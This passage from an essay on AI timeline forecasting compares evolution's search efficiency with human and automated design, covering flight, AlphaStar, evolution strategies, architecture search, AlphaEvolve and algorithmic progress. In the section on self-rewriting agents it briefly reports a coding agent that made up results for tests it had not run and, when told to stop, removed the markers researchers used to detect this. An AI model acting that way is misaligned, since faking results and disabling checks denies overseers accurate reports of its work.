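The research group AI Impacts studied one case, flight, more carefully. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares nine flying machines with the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, first by distance traveled per unit of energy and then by that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass.

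| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model airplane | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The size of evolution's advantage over engineers in flight efficiency depends almost entirely on whether the measure counts mass as well as distance. If it does, the albatross is only about 2 to 8 times as efficient as the best machine, the 747, which is more efficient than the butterfly. If only distance counts, the butterfly is 3,000 to 20,000 times as efficient as the best machine, a model airplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

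*Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, concludes that evolution's designs mostly outperformed human ones. AI Impacts treats the comparison as weak evidence, because the sample is small and neither the animals nor the machines were optimized for these measures alone. The albatross also has to feed, breed and survive storms, and the 747 has to carry passengers on a schedule.

The gap of 2 to 8 times is well below Christiano's typical range of 100 to 1,000 times, and the gap of 3,000 to 20,000 times is well above it. This counts against applying a constant factor to intelligence, at least until someone can say in advance which measure is right.

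### How the comparison enters the forecast

The neural-network and genome anchors assume a model with ten times the brain's computation per second. Cotra told Filan that she reached this factor by subtracting about one order of magnitude, because a transformative model wouldn't need to do everything a brain does, and adding about two, because human designs tend to be worse than natural ones.

Under the neural-network anchors, the training requirement grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the two orders of magnitude she allows for worse design raise the requirement by about four orders of magnitude. If she had used three, the top of Christiano's range, the requirement would have risen by another two orders of magnitude.

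The evidence for this adjustment is indirect. Almost everything in Christiano's table is about energy, but Cotra needed to know how many operations an artificial network takes to do what a brain does. The chip comparison doesn't help, because a chip that uses more electricity per operation doesn't need more operations. *Biological Anchors* describes a second check, in which Cotra compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power. She thought, for example, that DeepMind's StarCraft player was about as impressive as a honeybee. Alexander asks what the two are supposed to be equally impressive at, and it's hard to think of a good answer.

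Cotra also used the comparison for the lifetime anchor, to which she gave little weight. She likened the brain's computation per second to the energy an artifact uses while running, and the computation of a whole childhood to the energy needed to manufacture the artifact. Christiano's gaps were larger for manufacturing, about 3 to 5 OOM by her summary, and she took this as one reason to raise the lifetime anchor by 3 OOM. This analogy is even weaker. Bodies take little energy to manufacture because cells assemble proteins and fats very efficiently, which has no obvious connection with the computation needed to train a network.

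### A worse product can come from a better search

None of this shows that engineers search less efficiently than evolution. When Filan asked how blind nature could outperform clever people, Cotra answered that engineers have had far less time. A tiny fraction of humanity has worked on cameras for about a hundred years, while evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve eyes. Cameras are also catching up. According to Christiano's notes, a one-megapixel digital camera cost $10,000 in 1991, while a ten-megapixel phone camera cost about $15 by around 2018, so the price per pixel fell almost 7,000-fold.

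A forecast of the training requirement needs to compare both the quality of the products and the efficiency of the searches that found them. Quality affects how large the finished model must be. Search efficiency affects how much computation it takes to find a good design, and G measures the gain in this efficiency over evolution. To estimate G, we have to know how much computation each search would have used to reach the same quality.

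Suppose that engineers have used a fraction 1/k of evolution's search effort and their product is d orders of magnitude worse. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in their effort improves the product by a orders of magnitude. They would then need d/a orders of magnitude more effort to catch up, so:

log G = log k − d/a

For the first airplanes, whether engineers or evolution searched more efficiently depends on a, the orders of magnitude of performance gained per order of magnitude more tests. The Wright brothers tested about 200 model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901, and the Flyer took off two years later. It was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross at moving mass over distance, so d, the performance gap in orders of magnitude, is 1.7. If a million early birds and their ancestors lived in each of ten million generations, evolution tested 1e13 animals. The ratio of evolution's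 tests to the brothers' is k, so log k is 10.7. If a is 0.5, the brothers would have needed 3.4 orders of magnitude more tests to match the albatross, and their search was still about 7 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution's. If a is 0.1, they would have needed 17 orders of magnitude more tests, and evolution's search was about 6 orders of magnitude more efficient than theirs.

The bird population here is invented, and the 200 wings are only a small part of the effort behind the Flyer. It also relied on earlier gliders, an engine that the brothers' mechanic built and the example of birds, and a real measurement would have to count all of these. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists questions that would help, such as how long engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then match it, then double it, and how soon after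 matching evolution's performance they find a more efficient design. The project planned to ask these questions about some thirty problems, from jumping to producing light, but it had no results when AI Impacts described it.

Flight data provide a partial answer for one problem. Efficiency by mass and distance rose about 15-fold between the Wright Flyer in 1903 and the 747-400 in the late 1980s. Estimating *a* from this increase would require knowing how much design and testing the aviation industry did in those years. Calendar time alone isn't enough, because thousands of engineers can do far more in a year than the Wright brothers could. An AI forecast would also need that effort expressed in units of computation, and wind-tunnel work isn't measured that way.

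### How much data a learner needs

The brain's learning algorithm is the evolved product that matters most for these forecasts. People are very sample-efficient, meaning they need little data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Professional players of the video game Dota train for a few years, while OpenAI's system trained for the equivalent of 7,000 years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), yet Cotra judged it much less useful than a person for almost any job involving language.

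Training datasets have grown since then. In 2025, Alibaba released its Qwen3 language models, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. A child learns to speak from fewer than 100 million words. At about three-quarters of a word per token, GPT-3's training data contained more than 2,000 times as many words, and Qwen3's about 270,000 times as many.

Developers use more data because it makes a model of a given size more capable, not because learning algorithms have become 120 times less efficient. These models also learn about law, medicine and dozens of programming languages as well as how to speak. A fairer test gives the machine the same amount of data as the child and measures what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer. The first year's winners did better on its tests than some models trained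 on trillions of words. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic language understanding, so the results are weak evidence about harder skills, but they suggest that much of the apparent gap comes from what developers choose to train for.

Engineers can also use computation to make up for a lack of data. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University studied how well a language model can learn from 200 million tokens if computation is unlimited. They trained on the same text repeatedly, took steps to reduce memorization, made the networks larger and averaged the predictions of several. Together, these changes helped about as much as having five times the data. These methods use data more efficiently, but they wouldn't necessarily lower a forecast's FLOP requirement, because each token takes much more computation.

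The brain may similarly use more computation to learn from less data. At 1e15 FLOP/s, a child's brain performs about 4e23 FLOP in its first 13 years, slightly more than the 3.1e23 used to train GPT-3. Because the child hears thousands of times fewer words than GPT-3 was trained on, the brain uses thousands of times more computation per word. The comparison is rough, since a child also learns to see, move and deal with other people, and GPT-3 was worse than a teenager at reasoning. Still, a human advantage of 3 or more orders of magnitude in data doesn't imply a similar advantage in computation. Only the advantage in computation matters for forecasting training compute, except where data is so slow or expensive to collect that developers can't get enough of it.

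### Learning algorithms that nobody wrote

In 2020, Cotra doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm as sample-efficient as a person, partly because a person can reason about what a new fact implies and change only the beliefs it affects, while gradient descent applies the same update rule to every example. But she also thought a transformative model would have to learn as efficiently as a person. To speed up economic growth tenfold within a few years, it would need to learn new jobs as people do, or absorb new scientific ideas faster than human researchers could explain them.

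She therefore expected training to find the algorithm through meta-learning, as evolution apparently had. Dogs, for example, can learn over several months to guide blind people, a skill no wild ancestor needed, so selection seems to have produced a general ability to learn.

GPT-3 already had a limited version of this ability, called in-context learning. If its prompt contained a few examples of a new task, it could often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its parameters. Gradient descent found the procedure the network uses to learn from the prompt, and nobody wrote it by hand. This happened while the network was being trained to predict the next token, because text is easier to predict for a network that picks up patterns from earlier in the same document. Cotra found in-context learning impressive but noted that a person could do the tasks in under a minute from a description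 alone. She hadn't seen GPT-3 do anything that a typical person would first have to learn.

Later models, though trained mainly to predict text, have learned things that would take a person many hours to learn. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a book comes from its example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. The models they tested learned more from examples than by reasoning from rules, which is less than Cotra had in mind.

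The evidence so far supports both of Cotra's expectations about learning, but not her default assumption that training would need long horizons. The known improvements to hand-written training methods, such as the fivefold saving at Stanford, are small compared with the gap between people and machines. Training has produced a faster learner, but with feedback after every token instead of after months or years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the potential of short-horizon training as one of her main reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. She put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%.

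In-context learning doesn't change a model's parameters, so the model starts the next conversation without what it learned unless someone supplies notes. In June 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that this makes it hard to get humanlike work out of language models, because employees become useful by building up knowledge on the job. Patel (2025) disagreed with people who thought that the models of the time would transform the economy even if progress stopped. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes him calling the missing ability "a huge bottleneck". Models have since become able to do much longer tasks, but those tasks don't test whether a model can improve at a job over several months.

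Researchers disagree about whether training on easily collected data can also supply this ability. In Narayanan and Cotra's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside organizations, which limits how fast they can improve. Cotra asks whether a model could instead learn how to learn from games, code and other simulations, where data is easy to collect, then apply that skill elsewhere. If Narayanan is right, training may require the slow feedback assumed by the long-horizon hypothesis, which implies a gain over evolution of only 3 orders of magnitude. If simulations and text are enough, the short-horizon hypothesis, which implies a gain of 10 orders of magnitude, becomes more plausible.

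## How does evolutionary search compare with human design in machine learning?

Machine learning allows a more direct comparison than eyes or airplanes do, because researchers can run an evolutionary search and a human-designed method on the same problem and count the computation each uses. Cotra's argument from machine learning relies on a looser comparison between AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, and what evolution had achieved after the same amount of computation.

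### AlphaStar and a fraction of a second

AlphaStar's training took about 1e23 FLOP. Cotra supposes that our ancestors' brains together performed about 3e24 FLOP every second, so evolution matched AlphaStar's entire training computation every 0.03 seconds (or every 0.01 seconds at the 1e25 FLOP/s used in her evolution anchor). AlphaStar beat professional StarCraft players, but if its training had been only as efficient as evolution, it should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

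The same comparison for 2026 requires an estimate of the computation in the largest training run, since the leading companies no longer publish the figure. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 1e27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1 took in 2018. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for a run that is "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model. An older list from Epoch AI shows xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26. At 1e25 FLOP/s, these runs equal 50 to 130 seconds of evolution. The computation in the largest runs has grown about ten-thousandfold since AlphaStar, but it still equals only about two minutes of evolution's 1e16 seconds.

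This comparison sets one narrow skill against an animal's whole range of abilities. A pocket calculator outperforms every animal at long division without any training, but this shows only that animals were never selected for long division. They were never selected for StarCraft either, and AlphaStar can't find food or avoid a predator. A fair comparison would use the computation needed to evolve a good StarCraft player by selecting for nothing else, which might be far less than 1e41 FLOP. The objection has lost some of its force since 2020, because the largest runs now produce models that write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. But those models were trained on text that people wrote, and evolution had no comparable source of information.

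The comparison of seconds is also misleading, because no animal breeds in a hundredth of a second. The same computation could cover a small population evolving for a long time. At 1e10 FLOP per worm's life, 1e23 FLOP covers 1e13 lives, enough for a million worms over ten million generations. GPT-6 Astra's 1e27 FLOP would cover a million worms for about three billion years. A population that small would evolve more slowly than nature's 1e21 worms, and bigger brains would use up the computation faster. Still, much of the contrast between AlphaStar and a jellyfish comes from the number of animals alive at once, rather than from anything clever in AlphaStar's design.

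AlphaStar is an imperfect example of human design. It began by imitating almost a million games between human players, which alone made it better than most of those players. Its later training borrowed from evolution. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) identify Lamarckian evolution in AlphaStar (offspring inherit what their parents learned), as well as co-evolution between competing players and a method that keeps a varied set of good players instead of only the single best one. Sempere would also count the computation used to run the game, but this probably changes little, since Cotra expects running an environment to take much less computation than running the agent.

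Cotra uses the argument to support her view that evolution's total computation would probably be enough, and it is reasonable evidence for that view. It can't be used to estimate the size of G. Experiments in which both kinds of search had the same goal are better evidence for that.

### Evolving a network's parameters

The closest thing to a direct comparison between evolution and ordinary training comes from OpenAI. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans and colleagues (2017) trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, adds a small random change to every parameter of each copy, and tests each copy on the task. It then moves the original network toward the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Because it also uses information from the low-scoring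 copies, the method is closer to Nesterov's random search than to natural selection.

On 51 Atari games, the evolution strategy did better than a standard reinforcement learning method on 23 and worse on 28, with about the same total computation. It needed 3 to 10 times as much game experience, but each frame took about a third of the computation, partly because there was no backward pass. It was also very easy to spread across machines, which reduces training time but not total computation. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores.

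Gradient descent had almost no advantage here because reinforcement learning also has to estimate its slopes from noisy results. It has a much larger advantage when the computer can calculate the slopes exactly. OpenAI reported that on handwritten digit recognition, evolution strategies could be as much as 1,000 times (3 OOM) slower than backpropagation, the standard way to calculate these slopes. Digit networks often have 100,000 parameters or more, which puts the theoretical ceiling of n / 2 at 50,000 or more, well above the reported gap.

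Long-horizon training seems more like learning to play Atari games than recognizing digits, so gradient descent may have little advantage over evolutionary search there. If so, some of the three orders of magnitude gain that Cotra's long-horizon hypothesis implies would have to come from smaller populations and cleaner tests.

#### Tuning large language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) found that evolution strategies can fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. Researchers had long assumed this would fail because random changes in so many directions would mostly be useless. Qiu and colleagues took models already trained on text and trained them further on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With only 30 altered copies per step, a three-billion-parameter model went from solving 10% of the puzzles to about 60%, compared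 with about 33% for the best reinforcement learning result on the same model.

The result fits the theory that only a few directions matter in fine-tuning, because 30 trials per step could hardly have found a useful direction if all three billion parameters had mattered separately. Gradient descent had already done the part of training that takes the most compute. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning, and a number puzzle is a small test.

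Training a model from scratch with evolution strategies remains much harder than fine-tuning one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) uses random changes with a simpler mathematical structure, so that a graphics chip can run many altered copies of a model almost as efficiently as it runs one model for many users. The paper reports a hundredfold speedup over a straightforward evolution strategy for large populations. It also describes a small language model trained from scratch without gradients, but the training took populations of up to hundreds of thousands of copies, and the model was far from competitive. Evolution strategies are therefore a real alternative for fine-tuning, but the case for a large gain from gradients is strongest for initial training, where nearly every token supplies an exact gradient.

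### Evolving the design

Architectures are harder to improve by gradient descent than weights are, so researchers have tried automating the trial and error of designing them. In neural architecture search, a program generates designs, trains a network with each one, and uses the results to choose the next designs to try.

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2017) used one neural network to design others that classify small photographs. The designing network was rewarded according to the accuracy each design reached after training. The search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics chips, reportedly over about 28 days. This took about 3e21 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the best human design of a similar kind. A newer version of that human design had already reached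 3.46%.

Their search used reinforcement learning. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real et al., 2018) compared that method with evolution and random search on the same set of possible designs, with about 20,000 networks in each experiment. Evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning and ended with similar accuracy. Both did slightly better than random search.

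Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, questioned how much the search had contributed. They chose designs at random from the same options as DARTS, a leading search method. To save computation, they trained one large network containing all the options and used its parameters to score each candidate, instead of training every candidate separately. Their designs averaged 2.85% error in classifying photographs, against 2.76% for DARTS. On a language task, random search did slightly better than DARTS.

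Random search did so well because people had designed a search space full of good networks. They had already decided that the network would be a stack of repeated cells, so the search only had to choose the connections within a cell and pick its operations from a short list that researchers knew worked.

#### Starting from the Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes an evolutionary search that started from an even better design, the Transformer, which is the architecture behind modern language models. There were about 1e115 possible designs, so the search could test only a tiny fraction of them. To save computation, it trained every candidate briefly and gave more training only to the promising ones.

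The design that won the evolutionary search translated English into German as well as the original large Transformer, with about 38% fewer parameters. At larger sizes the improvement was small. The search did worse when it started from random designs instead of the Transformer. Developers of language models mostly kept the human design and made small changes to it, so the search didn't add much to what people had already found.

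Estimates of the energy used by an evolutionary search can be very inaccurate. An outside group estimated the energy this search used, and Google researchers later calculated that the estimate was about 88 times too high, largely because the search had trained much smaller models than the group assumed.

#### Starting from arithmetic

AutoML-Zero gave evolution far less help. Real, Liang, So and Le (2020) started with empty programs and let mutations insert, delete or change single instructions, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix. Each program had three parts: one to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The researchers tested each program on simple image classification problems and used the better ones to produce the next generation.

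The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, then improved on them with techniques such as averaging the parameters over time. The best program classified about 84% of the test images correctly, compared with about 82% for a simple hand-designed network. The researchers estimated that as few as one in 1e12 random programs might be accurate, so they built software that could test thousands of programs per second on each processor core. Even at that speed, 10,000 cores would need between 3 and 14 hours to test 1e12 programs.

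Very roughly, human researchers may have needed about a million times fewer trials than a search through 1e12 programs. This assumes they ran a million experiments on learning rules, probably an overestimate, between 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, an early neural network, and 1986, when backpropagation became widely known. But a human experiment and a program evaluation aren't the same size, and the researchers could draw on centuries of mathematics. AutoML-Zero also relied on human knowledge, because its designers knew what a learning algorithm looks like and chose its three-part structure and its instructions accordingly.

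In a later Google project, *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen and colleagues (2023) again started from a strong human design, the standard parameter-updating rule AdamW. The search took about 3,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, and people then simplified the winning program by hand. The resulting rule, Lion, cut the computation for some image models by up to a factor of five, but for language models it was only similar to or slightly better than the human design.

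| Search | What it could change | What people had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Layer sizes and connections | Convolutional layers, the training method |
| DARTS and the random search against it | Connections and operations inside a cell | The cell structure, a short list of proven operations |
| Evolved Transformer | Layers and connections in a translation model | A complete Transformer as the starting point |
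| AutoML-Zero | Every instruction in a short program | Three-part programs, basic mathematics, small test problems |
| Lion | The rule for updating parameters | AdamW as the starting point, and the final simplification |

This pattern makes it hard to give a single figure for G. The gain from judgment is q / p, where q is a researcher's chance of improving a design and p is the chance that a random change improves it. In the DARTS space, p is so high that judgment can add hardly anything, while among AutoML-Zero's programs p is tiny. An experiment in a space like that of DARTS is therefore weak evidence of how well evolution would do on its own, because the people who built the space had already done most of the search.

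### Letting a language model propose the changes

In the newest systems, a language model replaces random mutation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any new version.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few other good or unusual programs.
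3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt and asks a language model for an improvement.
4. The model writes an edit, which may change many lines at once.
5. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with cheap tests so that bad candidates fail early.
6. The program and its score go into the database, and the loop starts again.

A random mutation to a program usually breaks it. A language model has learned from a great deal of human code, so most of its edits make sense, and it can change several interdependent parts at once. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman et al., 2022) tested this by putting bugs into a short program and asking for one edit that would fix them all. Random edits had a reasonable chance of fixing a single bug, but as the number of bugs rose, their success rate fell toward zero much faster than the language model's. Theory predicts that foresight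 has this advantage when several parts have to change at once.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, the system matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also sped up one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. In a compute forecast, a 1% saving amounts to about 0.004 orders of magnitude.

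The number of trials that evolutionary search needs has fallen quickly. According to Google DeepMind, its earlier system FunSearch needed millions of proposals from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, needed only about 150 to beat AlphaEvolve's published answer for packing 26 circles into a square. It rejects edits that are too similar to earlier ones and shifts its requests toward whichever language models have been most useful. Its answer was only about 0.005% better, and its designers knew what score was possible, so the drop from thousands to 150 may overstate the progress. Still, going from millions of trials to hundreds is a reduction of about 4 orders of magnitude, mostly from better proposals.

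#### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, applies evolutionary search to the program that proposes the changes. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, make edits and run tests. The agent rewrites this software but leaves the language model unchanged. The system adds each working version to an archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions.

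After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second test, its score rose from 14% to 31%, overtaking Aider, a coding agent that people had developed for over a year. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Versions of the experiment without the archive, or without an improving agent to make the edits, did worse, so both selection and better variation contributed.

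The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor from later in 2025, chooses parents by how well their descendants do instead of by their own scores, and it needed less than half as much processor time on a similar test. In Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a language model writes programs that fight for control of a virtual computer. Each round adds a new program, and the strategies become more robust over time. The programs test each other, as predators and prey do in nature, so nobody has to write a new evaluator as they improve.

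Most of these systems depend on a score that somebody has defined, so their work is much narrower than open-ended research. They also exploit mistakes in the score. When Zhang and colleagues asked one agent to stop making up results for tests it hadn't run, it removed the markers they used to detect this.

#### When informed mutations are worth their cost

Fewer trials don't always mean less computation, because a random mutation takes almost no computation to propose and a language model's edit takes a lot. If a test takes T FLOP and a proposal takes L, the overall gain is:

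(q / p) × T / (T + L)

Suppose a language model uses 1e11 parameters for each token and writes 10,000 tokens per proposal. At two operations per parameter, L, the computation per proposal, is 2e15 FLOP. Suppose also that the model's edits are 1,000 times as likely to help as random ones. If each test takes 1e12 FLOP, the gain is about 0.5, so the language model's search takes twice as much computation as random search. If each test is a training run of 1e20 FLOP, generating the proposals adds little computation and the gain is about 1,000.

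AI research is mostly in the second situation, since testing an architecture means training a network. This favors informed search, but language models aren't independent evidence that computation can replace researchers, because their proposals are good as a result of learning from what human programmers and scientists had already worked out. A forecaster who counts only the 150 trials leaves out that human work and the computation used to train the model.

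### How much of human design is trial and error?

The value of research effort also depends on how researchers find their ideas. If they mostly try things and keep what works, q may not be much higher than p.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gives a well-known reason to doubt the value of researchers' insight. He describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, especially search and learning, eventually did much better. He concludes that researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

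Sutton's examples are about knowledge of a subject, such as how experts play chess. They don't show that people find learning algorithms by blind search. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks, for instance, succeeded at vision partly because people built in the assumption that an object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks seems right, so *The Bitter Lesson* is weaker evidence against research effort than it first appears, since it only counts against using that effort to encode what experts know about a subject.

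*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) is a more direct example. In it, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, changed the part of the network that processes each token separately, so that one set of values controls how much of another gets through. He tested five versions with the same number of parameters as the usual design, and all five predicted text better. He offered no explanation for why they worked, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Many leading language models have since adopted one of the five, SwiGLU.

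Five out of five is a very high success rate, though Shazeer's joke is often quoted to show that AI research is guesswork. Even if he had tried and discarded another fifty ideas, his success rate of one in eleven would be far higher than that of random changes to a program. He couldn't explain the result, but he was varying a kind of gate that had already worked in other networks. Researchers can have good judgment about what to try without a theory of why it works.

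Published ideas do less well when other researchers compare them in the same software. Narang and colleagues (2021), at Google, tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer this way and found that most made no meaningful difference. The ones that helped were mostly minor or came from people who had used that same software. Because all these ideas had looked good enough to publish, the success rate for everything researchers try must be lower.

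In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says AI companies use a great deal of computation on experiments to find out which training recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. Companies wouldn't need most of these experiments if they could predict the results by reasoning alone.

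#### Designs that came from reasoning

Some important designs started with an argument. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft noticed that a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the training examples, so overfitting didn't explain the difference. They reasoned that the deeper network should be able to match the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input along unchanged, so the training method must be failing to find this solution. They added connections that carry the input forward by default, leaving the layers to learn only a correction. These connections made it possible to train networks with 152 layers, and almost every large model still uses them.

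Mathematics can also replace experiments more directly. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) worked out how to adjust a network's training settings as it gets wider, so that settings chosen for a small model also suit a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. That is about 3 orders of magnitude less than 100 full-size trials would have taken, although developers without the theory would also have done much of their tuning on smaller models.

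Human reasoning and automated search sometimes produce the same design. In 2017, Google researchers found Swish, the function used in SwiGLU, with an automated search over combinations of simple mathematical operations. Other researchers had already proposed the same function without such a search.

The best direct test involves the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In 1991, Sepp Hochreiter showed mathematically that the training signal in networks with a memory tends to shrink or explode as it passes back through many time steps. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM around a path on which the signal keeps its strength, and published it in 1997. In 2015, Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever used mutation and selection to search more than 10,000 architectures for something better. They found one that beat the LSTM on some tasks but not all. They also found that the LSTM did much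 better when one of its gates started nearly open, so that the network retains information by default. Other researchers had recommended this small adjustment 15 years earlier.

The search's 10,000 trials added little to the LSTM, a design that came from understanding the problem. Because the LSTM was among the starting designs, the search doesn't show how many trials evolution would have needed to invent it. AutoML-Zero suggests the number needed from scratch could be enormous, while the random search against DARTS suggests it's small once people have chosen the right parts. Human judgment therefore seems to save the most computation early on, when people decide what kind of thing to look for, and much less when all that remains is choosing among reasonable-looking variations.

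## How much computation has research saved, and how much does it use?

Comparisons with automated search give the value of human judgment on one problem at a time, while measurements of algorithmic progress cover a whole field's work. Research doesn't change evolution's total of about 1e41 FLOP, so every tenfold fall in the training requirement adds 1 OOM to G, the efficiency gain over evolution. Algorithmic progress therefore measures how fast G grows but not where it started, since nobody knows how far ahead of evolution the methods of 2012 or 2020 already were.

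### From AlexNet to language models

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. The most efficient classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computing about 11 times cheaper.

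Cotra's report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, also gives two other comparisons. The running time of commercial software on a standard set of optimization problems had halved every 13 months for 21 years, and Christiano's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed that the computing requirement for a transformative model would halve more slowly than most of this evidence suggested, every 2 to 3.5 years. Image classification has a clear benchmark that many researchers work on directly, but nobody can tune a method on a transformative model before one exists. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its computing requirement halved. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

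Progress turned out to be faster than the AlexNet trend, although these were sensible reasons for caution. Hernandez and Brown had already reported some faster cases. In translation, the Transformer beat a 2014 system three years later using 61 times less computation, so the computation needed fell roughly fourfold each year. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task, since researchers had already found most of the easy savings for AlexNet-level image recognition, while the best language models still had a lot of room to improve.

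In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language model results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. Their range of 5 to 14 months means that it fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. The range is wide partly because models gained better algorithms and more computation at the same time. Few people have trained an old architecture with a modern amount of computation, so the researchers had to infer how well it would have performed.

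John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model put algorithmic progress at about 3-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 1.3-fold. Physical computation also grew faster than they expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer. But on a logarithmic scale, algorithms accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between the predicted 3.6-fold total growth and the actual 10.7-fold. Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated how quickly research would reduce the computation required.

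Her caps on progress by 2100, 2 or 3 OOM for most of the hypotheses, now also look too low. At a 3-fold improvement a year, 2 OOM takes about four years and 3 OOM a little over six, so language models have already had roughly as much progress as she allowed for the century. Savings on language tasks may not carry over completely to a transformative model, but the caps would hold only if those savings carried over very poorly.

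### Savings that depend on scale

The savings depend on the size of the training run, which a single annual rate doesn't show. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, which earlier work had put at about 22,000-fold. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations described elsewhere added a further factor of less than ten.

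Most of the missing gain came from the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. The Transformer saves little computation in small models, but its advantage grows with the amount used in training. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to large models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from this change. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the usual figures suggest.

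Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design reduces the compute needed 1.1-fold at 1e20 FLOP and 4-fold at 1e25. If the saving keeps growing at the same rate, it will be about 15-fold at 1e30. A company that measures progress at its largest scale will therefore find a much larger saving than a laboratory that tests the design on small models.

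He also describes how a company probably calculates its annual gain. It looks up how much computation last year's algorithms would have needed to match this year's model, then divides by what this year's model used. If the old algorithms would have needed 1e26 FLOP and the new model used 3e25, the gain is about 3-fold. But the new model also used three times as much computation as last year's, which used 1e25. With only 1e25 FLOP, the new algorithms might produce a model that the old ones could match with 2.5e25, a gain of 2.5-fold. The smaller number better measures what research achieves without more hardware.

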